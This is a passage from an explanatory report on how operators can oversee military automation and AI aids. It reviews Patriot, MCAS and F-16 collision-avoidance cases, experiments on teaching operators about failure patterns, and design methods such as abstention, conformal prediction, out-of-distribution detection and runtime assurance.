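The US National Transportation Safety Board examined both crashes and an earlier flight that narrowly avoided disaster. Boeing had considered the possibility of unintended MCAS operation, but the Board found that pilots' responses to it varied and didn't match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard ratings.

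Like restarting the Patriot at Dhahran, the override was a remedy that depended on the operators recognising the problem in time. A manufacturer that plans to rely on such a remedy should test whether ordinary users, with the training they will actually have, recognise the failure and respond correctly.

### What carries over to systems that learn

Patriot, Aegis and MCAS mostly followed rules that people had written. Once engineers understood Patriot's clock error, they could calculate it for any running time and write a correction. Before the 2003 war, planners could in principle have compared the Tornado's descent with Patriot's written criteria for identifying missiles. A trained classifier usually has no written criteria to check, so planners would have to test it on many simulated flights and might still miss a flight that causes a mistake.

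The organisational problems carry over more easily. An army can use a learned system in conditions its designers didn't expect, as happened with Patriot in both wars. Developers can know about a weakness and not tell the crew. Crews can also learn to trust a system without learning how to spot its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tests for automation bias among US military cadets, at a time when the United States has used AI to support decisions in its war against Iran.

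Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Tornado case partly supports this, because a crew with a minute to decide couldn't fix the missile criteria or replace missing communications equipment. Dhahran is a counterexample, because the Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and even without the last update, a clear instruction to restart the system every few hours would have kept the clock error too small to matter.

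Developers of learned systems could repeat the mistake in the Dhahran message. If they tell the officer with the vehicle classifier that "performance may degrade in poor visibility", the officer still has to guess when to stop relying on it. "Ignore its labels if you can't see the treeline" gives the officer a condition to check and something to do. Testers would first have to establish, though, that being unable to see the treeline is a good sign that the classifier will fail.

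## Does teaching operators how a system fails improve their decisions?

Operators usually make better decisions when they know how a system fails, as long as the failures follow a simple rule or the system warns them in time. In experiments, people learned rules such as "it gets small circles wrong", but struggled when the system also made random errors. Telling people how often a system is wrong helped them use it sensibly. Explaining how it works, or why it might make mistakes, sometimes led people to trust it too much. Most participants were students or online workers, and few faced time pressure like that of the Patriot missile crew in 2003, who had one minute to decide.

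### From a warning to a better decision

A rule such as "ignore its labels if you can't see the treeline" improves a decision only if the officer remembers the rule, believes it, applies it when a foggy picture arrives, and then labels the vehicle more accurately than the classifier would have. Experiments often measure only one of these steps, so a good result may not lead to better decisions.

Psychologists call a person's beliefs about a system, including beliefs about when it fails, a mental model. Researchers can measure it by asking people how often the system is right, or whether it will be right about the next case. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), for example, examines how users' exposure to a system and the noticeability of its errors affect how well they estimate its reliability.

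Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people follow the aid when it is right and when it is wrong. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) calls relying on an aid too much "misuse" and too little "disuse". A warning that reduces misuse can easily increase disuse, so an experiment that measures only one could make a bad warning look good. Researchers measure trust separately, usually with a questionnaire.

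Finally, researchers compare the person using the aid with the person alone and the aid alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use the term complementarity for cases where the pair does better than either alone. They point out that many studies show only that people do better with an AI's advice than without it. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person could improve just by always following it, and it isn't clear why the person is needed.

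Complementarity can fail because people follow the AI in the wrong cases, which teaching might fix. It can also fail because no way of combining the person's and the AI's judgments would help, either because their accuracy is too unequal or because they make too many of the same mistakes. If the officer and the classifier misread the same foggy pictures, knowing that fog causes errors won't improve the labels, though it may persuade the officer to wait for better weather.

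### Learning where an AI goes wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how easily people learn an AI's error boundary. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played a game, with 25 assigned to each version. They had to decide whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI's recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer.

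A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 80 per cent. The game randomly set what made an object defective, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

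People did learn, but slowly. In one game, Marvin made mistakes only on small circles, and got every one of them wrong. The worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. The worker was then surprised by small blue circles, learned about those too, made a mistake on another small red one, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before about the 45th round, even though the rule had only two parts and no exceptions. An officer whose classifier is wrong once in 50 pictures would see errors much less often, and might never find out about some of them.

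Several features of the boundary affected how well workers did:

- **Simplicity.** Workers scored higher when the errors fell under one combination, such as red squares, than when they fell under two, such as red squares and small circles.
- **Number of features.** Scores generally fell as objects had more visible features. This makes sense, because people then have more possible rules to consider. With three yes-or-no features, there are 12 possible rules that combine two features. With six, there are 60.
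- **Specific errors.** For a given number of features, scores rose when the combination had more parts. "Small red squares" is a longer rule than "red squares", but it covers fewer objects, so workers could accept Marvin's advice more often.
- **Randomness.** Workers learned less well when Marvin didn't follow the rule strictly, especially when it also made errors where the rule said it should be right.

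The table shows the four versions that tested randomness, with the average value of accepting Marvin's advice in each, calculated from the payments.

| Errors where the rule applies | Errors elsewhere | Value of accepting where the rule applies | Value of accepting elsewhere | Did workers learn the best choice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Yes, over time |
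| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Yes, over time |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Yes, but with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Hardly: about half chose it throughout |

In the last version, accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule was worth only a cent more than pressing the button. Some workers may have understood the pattern and decided that the extra cent wasn't worth the risk of losing 16 cents, so the pattern was probably easier to learn than the result suggests. But many real systems are like this version, with a known weak spot and some scattered errors elsewhere, so the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes operators will work out the pattern for themselves.

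Bansal and colleagues present the scores only in charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. They also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which left about 19 per version and may have removed some who tried but failed to learn. Most importantly, workers had to discover the rule from their losses. The experiment shows which rules people can learn, but not how much better they would do if told the rule at the start. Telling them would presumably help most with rules that are simple to follow but slow to discover.

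Bansal and colleagues suggest that a scratchpad recording and summarising the system's past errors could help people cope with a slightly more complex error boundary. They also advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are less random, because people will correct more of them. This advice repeats the strong claim about predictable failure, which their results make more plausible for simple tasks.

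The method relies on errors having a pattern that operators can learn. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, assume that many failures of real automation are systematic. They studied 60 command and control teams, each with one person and two software agents. Researchers still have much to learn about which patterns people handle best. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

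### When an update breaks what people have learned

An officer who has learned a classifier's weaknesses may do worse with a more accurate version. Suppose the old version is classifier A from the earlier comparison, which fails on every foggy picture and no others. Of every 1,000 pictures, 100 are foggy. If the officer labels those and gets 90 right, the officer and classifier together are 99 per cent accurate.

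The developer then offers a choice of two updates:

| | Old version | Update X | Update Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear pictures right (of 900) | 900 | 850 | 900 |
| Foggy pictures right (of 100) | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Accuracy with an officer who still takes over in fog | 99% | 94% | 99% |

X is the most accurate classifier but gives the worst result when paired with the officer. Its improvement in fog doesn't help, because the officer was already labelling those pictures, and its 50 new errors are in clear air, where the officer trusts it. Telling the officer about the update won't help unless the new errors have a pattern. If they all fall on 100 snowy pictures, the officer can label those too, and together they will get 980 right (800 + 90 + 90). That is still fewer than before the update, and the officer has twice as many pictures to label.

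Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this effect with the same kind of game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Workers' performance fell after an update at round 75 broke the mental model they had learned, according to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal's 2021 doctoral thesis, includes these experiments. It reports that incompatible updates made the human and AI perform worse together even though the AI itself had become more accurate, while compatible updates made them perform better.

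The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. For X it is 850/900, or 94 per cent, and for Y it is 100 per cent. Developers normally train a model by adjusting it to minimise a loss, L, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. To make an update more compatible, they can add a second term:

new loss = L + λ × D

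Here D is the new model's loss on only the examples the old model got right, and λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses. When λ is zero, the developer trains for accuracy alone. The larger λ is, the more the training penalises new errors compared with old ones.

A simplified version that just counts errors shows the trade-off. X makes 70 errors, 50 of them new, so its total is 70 + 50λ. Y makes 80 errors and none of them is new, so its total is 80. Training would favour X when λ is below 0.2 and Y when it is above. (Real training uses a smoother measure than a count of errors, but the principle is the same.)

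Microsoft says that developers can sometimes train a more compatible update without a significant loss in accuracy. When the loss would be too great, it says, developers will need good ways to explain to users how the model has changed.

The added term also has limits. It gives equal weight to every case the old version got right, including cases where operators had never learned to trust it. Like an accuracy score, it also doesn't weight errors by harm. An army could give some examples more weight, but it would first need to find out what its operators rely on. D covers only the training examples, so it offers no direct protection in conditions they leave out.

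### Telling people how often an aid is wrong

Researchers in Toronto tested how people are affected by knowing the reliability of a combat identification aid, a rifle-mounted device that works much like the IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment on aircraft. If a target doesn't reply to the device's signal, it is "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

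A soldier needs to know how often friends fail to reply in order to interpret "unknown". Suppose half of all targets are enemies and half are friends, and 20 per cent of friends don't reply. Out of 100 targets, 50 enemies and 10 friends will be "unknown", so the odds are 5 to 1 that an unknown target is an enemy. If 40 per cent of friends don't reply, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1.

Now suppose that shooting a friend is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go. With the more reliable device, the soldier should fire at an unknown target only if what they see is at least 10/5 = 2 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. With the less reliable device, it should be at least 10/2.5 = 4 times as likely. A soldier who doesn't know which device they have can't know how much evidence to require.

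This calculation comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity (how well people tell enemies from friends) from response bias (how readily they call something an enemy). A simple accuracy score combines the two. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) compared people's actual response bias with the best possible bias for the aid they were using. The difference shows whether people relied on the aid too much or too little.

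Participants in the simulation found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability themselves. Those who were told the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. So after training, a soldier can answer test questions about an aid correctly and still use it badly.

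In follow-up work, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) examined how to display the aid's reliability. People got better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol on the display faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer and its reliability than when it showed them separately. A soldier therefore probably benefits more from seeing a faded "unknown" on the display than from reading a reliability figure in a manual.

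A vague warning can make people readier to shoot without making them better at telling enemies from friends. Suppose a soldier correctly fires at 80 per cent of enemies and wrongly fires at 10 per cent of friends, and after a warning these rates rise to 90 and 20 per cent. The soldier's bias towards firing has increased, but their sensitivity is the same (2.12 both times on the usual measure).

In an experiment by Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin (2008), 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 people. When their instructions described a general threat, the reservists reported more enemies. They didn't correctly identify significantly more enemies, and they were marginally more likely to mistake a friend or civilian for one. Clearer signs that someone was hostile did make them more accurate. The threat was an enemy rather than a faulty machine, but a warning as general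 as "this system may fail" might also make operators suspicious of everything without helping them find the errors.

### Explanations that increase trust too much

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three experiments in which American university students looked at slides of an army training area and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

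This suggests that explaining an aid's errors can mainly make people more willing to excuse them. A student who thinks "it made that mistake because the shadow looked like a person" may forgive the aid more readily, but the explanation helps the student find the next error only if they look for similar shadows. Telling operators a condition they can check is therefore more useful than telling them why the system failed.

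Knowing how a system works can also make people's decisions worse. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with a writing assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant does, and others had read how it works. Those who read how it works understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. This is evidence against assuming that technical knowledge makes people more careful. It doesn't show that specific warnings are harmful, because neither description told people to look for bad grammar.

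Explanations of individual answers have a similar problem. Bansal reports experiments in which people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants, and people and the AI were about equally good at the tasks. People with the AI's help did better than either did alone, but adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve their performance further. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people do worse when that answer was wrong.

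One version showed people the case for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and added the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. For example, when the AI wrongly called a book review positive with 62.7 per cent confidence, the display highlighted the review's most negative sentence as well as its most positive one. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, which is when it was more likely to be wrong. However, overall results were not significantly better than with the confidence score alone.

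Language models add another difficulty because they can fluently justify almost any answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An officer using a language model to summarise intelligence should probably prefer "I'm not sure, but" to another paragraph of reasons, provided that the model's confidence is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

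Given useful signals and some practice, people can rely on an AI selectively. Steyvers and Kumar describe work by Tejeda and colleagues in which participants took account of their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and did almost as well as the best possible strategy. This seems to contradict earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement even though the algorithm was more accurate. But Dietvorst's participants chose between the two only once and didn't learn the outcome, while Tejeda's made many decisions, which is closer to an operator's daily work.

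### Does a predictable system make people careless?

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did several tasks at once in a simple flight simulator while an automated system dealt with engine faults, occasionally missing one. The volunteers were much worse at noticing the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. This problem did not appear when monitoring the engine was their only task.

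The automation failed at a constant rate, but the volunteers had no rule for predicting which faults it would miss. If they had known that it missed only oil pressure faults, they could reasonably have watched that gauge and ignored the rest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a known failure rate than against teaching people the conditions in which a system fails.

Teaching operators about a system's simple weakness may lead them to miss its other errors. An officer who knows that the classifier fails in fog may stop checking clear pictures, and then won't notice if an update or a new enemy trick causes errors in those too. Random checks of clear pictures can reveal such errors. Suppose that 5 per cent of the classifier's labels on clear pictures become wrong. An officer who checks one clear picture in ten at random, and recognises the errors they see, will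 find an error about once in every 200 clear pictures (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005) and has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 600.

People might not keep up these checks. The volunteers in 1993 were worse at monitoring when they also had other work to do, and military operators almost always have other work. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) told the US government that developers should tell users about any known limit on the conditions in which an AI system works. It also said that over 40 years of research show that such systems often create new errors, because people are expected to make up for what the AI can't do. Both points seem right, so an army should tell the officer about the fog but shouldn't treat the warning as a complete solution.

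A little general knowledge of AI may also lead people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a bit more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge, so the study doesn't prove that an introductory course on AI would cause automation bias. But it is a reason to teach operators about the specific system they will use instead of giving them a short course on AI in general.

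### How far the results apply to soldiers

Few of these experiments involved serious danger or trained military operators. Workers in the Marvin game could lose 16 cents. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes the most realistic experiment, in which 12 American military police soldiers fired live ammunition under time pressure. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable, and they wore goggles that reduced their vision by different amounts.

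How well the soldiers could see had a clear effect (F(2, 22) = 8.17, p = 0.002). This gives a partial eta squared of about 0.43, so visibility accounted for roughly 43 per cent of the variation left after allowing for other factors and for differences between soldiers. With 12 soldiers, this is a very rough estimate. The experiment varied the soldiers' vision and the aid's reliability, so it can't show how much a better warning would have helped them. It does suggest that researchers who test warnings with perfectly clear pictures are leaving out something important, because an operator who can't see well has less to compare the aid with.

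Soldiers may also behave differently from civilians. In *Leading the Convoy*, military and civilian participants experienced the same simulation differently and made different decisions. Training might make soldiers better at following a rule under pressure, or more willing to fire when an aid is silent. Even the cadets in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's 2026 work have less operational experience than the officers who would use such systems in war.

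Steyvers and Kumar add that some laboratory tasks are so simple that people don't need to learn much to use an AI well. Bansal and colleagues found that people did worse as the number of features grew, and a planning agent with access to dozens of databases has many more features than a coloured shape. The experiments therefore support teaching operators that a classifier performs poorly in fog more strongly than teaching them every way an agent can fail.

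### Rate, conditions or a warning?

The value of each kind of information depends on what the operator can do with it. Suppose a classifier mislabels 80 of 100 foggy pictures and 20 of 900 clear ones, so it is 90 per cent accurate overall. The officer is also 90 per cent accurate, in any weather, but has time to label only 100 of the 1,000 pictures.

| What the officer knows | Which 100 pictures the officer labels | Correct labels in total |
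| --- | --- | --- |
| The error rate | 100 at random | 900 |
| The classifier fails in fog | The foggy ones | 970 |
| A warning on 100 pictures, which include 60 of the 100 errors | The ones with a warning | 950 |

Knowing the error rate doesn't help the officer choose pictures here, but it does help an operator who has to combine an aid's answer with other evidence, as in the Toronto experiments.

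Knowing about the fog helps most in this example, and it would still help if the officer sometimes forgot. If the officer mistakenly accepted the classifier's labels on a quarter of the foggy pictures, the total would be about 952. The warning would do as well as the rule if it caught 80 of the errors instead of 60. It would do worse than the rule if its confidence scores were as uninformative as those of some agents on the GAIA benchmark.

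The officer can also use both. If the officer had time to label 20 more pictures, and a warning flagged 20 clear ones of which the classifier had mislabelled 10, the officer could raise the total from 970 to 978. Labelling 20 more clear pictures at random would lower it slightly, to about 968, because the classifier is more accurate than the officer in clear air.

An army should therefore first teach operators to recognise the few conditions that cause the most harm. It should use warnings for errors that have no simple pattern, after testing that the warnings identify errors. If it has only an error rate, it should give that rate for each kind of answer the aid can produce, since a soldier who sees "unknown" needs to know how often targets with that label are friendly.

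## Can a system be designed to fail predictably?

Designers can make many failures predictable, but usually by having the system do less. They can limit it to listed conditions, make it decline cases when its confidence is low, add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, or let a simple controller take over when a complex one nears a limit. One such controller has saved F-16 pilots who were about to hit the ground. These methods work best when stopping is safe, but an air defence system under attack may not be able to stop safely. The evidence is much weaker for AI agents that use language models than for narrower systems.

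### Staying inside the operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions that a system has been designed, tested and approved for. The vehicle classifier's envelope might be daylight, one type of drone camera, heights of 200 to 600 metres and visibility of at least 2 kilometres. Before each picture, a separate program checks the clock, the altimeter and a visibility gauge, and blocks the label if any reading is out of range. The officer then knows in advance which conditions will produce no answer.

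The limits need a margin for measurement errors. If the classifier gets worse below 2 kilometres and the gauge can read 500 metres too high, the program should block labels whenever the gauge shows less than 2.5 kilometres. To keep labels from flickering on and off when visibility hovers around that point, designers might restore them only above 3 kilometres. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, also suggest a safety margin and warn that a system may have trouble detecting the edge of its envelope. They add that how to validate an envelope is still an open research question.

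This method fails when the list leaves out a condition that matters. If nobody thought to list snow, the program will let the classifier label snowy pictures. Some conditions also can't be measured with an instrument. A gauge can measure visibility, but not whether the enemy has started using inflatable decoys.

### Declining when confidence is low

A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This helps people foresee particular failures, as long as the confidence scores discriminate between right and wrong answers. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 pictures to label:

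| Lowest confidence at which it gives a label | Pictures labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate on labelled pictures | Pictures left for the officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 100 |
| 95% | 700 | 7 | 1% | 300 |

*Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) describes two ways to choose the threshold. If the officer has time to label only 100 pictures, the army can require the classifier to label 90 per cent of the full set and accept an error rate of 3.3 per cent. If the army can't tolerate an error rate above 1 per cent, it can fix that rate instead, but the officer then has to label 300 pictures. With some systems, a strict error target would mean rejecting most cases.

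A system that is unsure of a precise answer can sometimes give a broader one. In Davis's example, a classifier must be at least 90 per cent confident to give an answer. It is 61 per cent sure that a vehicle is a Toyota saloon, 84 per cent sure that it is a saloon and 98 per cent sure that it is a car, so it answers "car". An officer who only needs to know whether a vehicle is military might find such an answer just as useful.

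Having a system abstain when its confidence is low doesn't prevent errors it makes with high confidence. Davis cites a US Air Force target classifier that was right 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident. A confidence threshold of 80 per cent would probably have let most of its errors through.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The system gives a set of possible answers, and the guarantee concerns how often that set contains the true one. With a 5 per cent error target, it works like this:

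1. Testers collect 199 pictures whose true labels they know and which the developer didn't use in training.
2. They score each picture as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the true label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 190th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new picture, the system keeps every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every label with at least 15 per cent confidence.

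If the classifier gives a new picture 70 per cent for "lorry", 25 per cent for "rocket launcher" and 5 per cent for "tank", the set contains "lorry" and "rocket launcher". The officer can treat any set with more than one label as an abstention and look at the picture.

The number 190 is (199 + 1) × 0.95. If the new picture comes from the same mix as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190, in which case the set contains the true label.

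The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over many possible batches of 199 pictures as well as over new pictures. With any particular batch, the long-run figure will usually be between 92 and 98 per cent. The guarantee also does not mean that 95 per cent of single labels are right. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain one label, and all 50 misses are among those, then 8.3 per cent of the single labels are wrong.

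As Aaron Roth warned the National Academies workshop, an average can also hide a group on which the method does very badly. Suppose 2.5 per cent of the pictures are foggy, and the sets contain the true label for 97 per cent of clear pictures but only 17 per cent of foggy ones. The average is 95 per cent (0.975 × 0.97 + 0.025 × 0.17). If the army moves to a delta where half the pictures are foggy, or the enemy makes enough smoke to have the same effect, the average falls to 57 per cent. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new pictures don't resemble the old ones.

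Testers could set a separate threshold for fog if they had at least 19 foggy pictures, the minimum for a 5 per cent target, but they can't set one for a trick the enemy hasn't used yet.

Engineers have also used the method for robots. According to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a system called FAIL-Detect looks for signals that tend to accompany failure and uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that changes as the task goes on.

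### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input is "out of distribution" if it is unlike the system's training data. One common kind of detector turns each picture into a set of numbers and flags a new picture if its numbers are too far from those of the training pictures. It can warn of conditions that nobody listed in advance, such as snow.

A detector's flag means that a picture is unusual, but the label may still be right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a new type of vehicle. A detector that flags 8 of them and 5 per cent of the rest will raise about 58 flags, and only about one in seven will be for the new vehicle. The detector may also miss dangerous errors in pictures that look ordinary. If the enemy starts hiding launchers inside civilian lorries, for example, the pictures will look familiar and the label "lorry" will leave out the launcher.

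Current detectors notice corrupted data better than they notice many other changes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. When the lander itself began to respond differently, the best detector involved a trade-off with delay, which could matter a great deal to a pilot. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for a related task, predicting how accurate a model will be on changed data. The methods worked on some changes, such as artificial corruption of images, but not on every kind of real-world change.

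Choosing a detector is also hard. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector for one set of images was often not the best for another. It also found that a widely used test was flawed, with at least one supposedly unfamiliar picture duplicating a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, says that researchers have done little to verify these detectors in safety-critical fields and that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. An army should therefore test a detector on the changes it expects, and treat the absence of a warning as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

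### Letting a simpler controller take over

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

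*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces runtime assurance with an aircraft example. A monitor watches the aircraft while the main controller, which may be a person or a complex program, flies it. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers call the version that switches between two controllers the Simplex architecture.

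The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit, while the backup can still work. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop from speed v. At 20 metres per second, that is 25 metres. If the monitor triggers the brakes only when the car is 20 metres from a wall, a crash is inevitable. A delay of a tenth of a second before braking adds 2 metres, so the monitor should act when the car is at least 27 metres from the wall.

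Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that path would come within a set buffer of the terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre. Engineers also had to make sure it didn't act too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that a manoeuvre wouldn't be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

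Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Its own operating envelope excludes landing, aerial refuelling, and any time a subsystem it needs has failed. Pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off and lose its protection.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the figures as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of successes doesn't give its failure rate, but these records are still much stronger evidence than a simulation.

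Runtime assurance makes the form of a failure predictable and limits its severity. Nobody has to know why the main controller went wrong, because the response is always the same. Engineers can verify the monitor and backup without verifying the main controller, and don't have to repeat that work whenever the main controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that people still need some confidence in the main controller. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and on working sensors. A faulty navigation sensor might cause the system to mistake up for down and pull the aircraft into the ground, so the system has to check its own inputs.

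Airliners use a similar idea. *Certified Control* (2021) says that the Boeing 777 has a complex controller and a secondary one, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design.

A newer method blends the pilot's commands with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on a modified F-16. The pilot had full control far from a limit, and the backup's share rose smoothly as the aircraft approached one. The aircraft stayed within its limits on g-force, height and position in all 14 tests over five flights, even when the pilot tried to break them. By the zero-failure calculation, 14 successes would only show that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics behind the design.

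In those flights, the runtime assurance system supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which runtime assurance supervised a neural network, using a detailed model of the same aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan for a flight test with a neural network, in which a second monitor and a human safety pilot would back up the runtime assurance.

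The method works only if a simple program can check the limit. A monitor that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground can do this with a map and the aircraft's height, speed and direction. A monitor that stopped the classifier from labelling a civilian lorry as a rocket launcher would have to distinguish the two itself, and the army bought the classifier because there was no simple way to do that.

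### When stopping isn't safe

A backup controller has to take the system to a safe state, one in which it can remain without harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of cars and helicopters stopping, aeroplanes flying in circles, and spacecraft entering a safe orbit. These states are not always safe, since a car might stop on a railway crossing and a circling aeroplane will run out of fuel.

An air defence system that stops leaves its unit exposed. Suppose an unidentified object is either a missile that will kill ten soldiers or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, and a shot would certainly destroy it. If p is the probability that it is a missile, holding fire leads to 10p deaths on average and firing leads to 2(1 − p). Holding fire leads to fewer deaths on average only if p is below one in six. The designer of an automatic system has to choose whether it fires or holds fire when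 it is unsure, and either choice can kill people.

Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, proposes that such aids should "safe fail". An air and missile defence aid would detect its uncertainty, alert the operators and return to manual operation. This is safe only if the crew can do the work by hand in time, which they may not manage in a heavy missile attack.

Giving an air-defense system a reduced mode may be better than switching it off. In that mode it could, for example, keep engaging objects on a clearly ballistic path and leave the rest to the crew. But a Patriot apparently mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile in 2003, so testers would have to check the reduced mode as carefully as the full one.

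### Handing over in time

A human needs time to review each case, and the cases often arrive together. Suppose the officer can label three pictures a minute, and sudden smoke makes the classifier hand over 12 a minute. After ten minutes, 90 pictures are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour. Each abstention may be reasonable, but the officer and the classifier together will have failed if the vehicles have driven away by then.

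The army should therefore test the handover with the heaviest load it expects, not the average one. It also needs a rule for pictures the officer can't get to in time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for AI agents, lets an agent ask a person a question and use a default answer if none arrives in time. In its example, a customer with two orders asks to cancel one, and the agent needs to know which. A good default is easy to find here because the agent can leave both orders alone, but finding one for an air defence battery is much harder.

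Designers can look for such problems before they build anything. Larwood and colleagues propose a framework with five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what the human and the machine each do, and when.
2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Ask general questions about how each of these exchanges could fail.
4. Make the answers specific to the system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

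One set of questions is about the machine's accuracy, persistent errors, variation between runs, sensitivity to small changes, handling of uncertainty and behaviour near the limits of its operating range. Another is about whether people will use the output as the designer intended.

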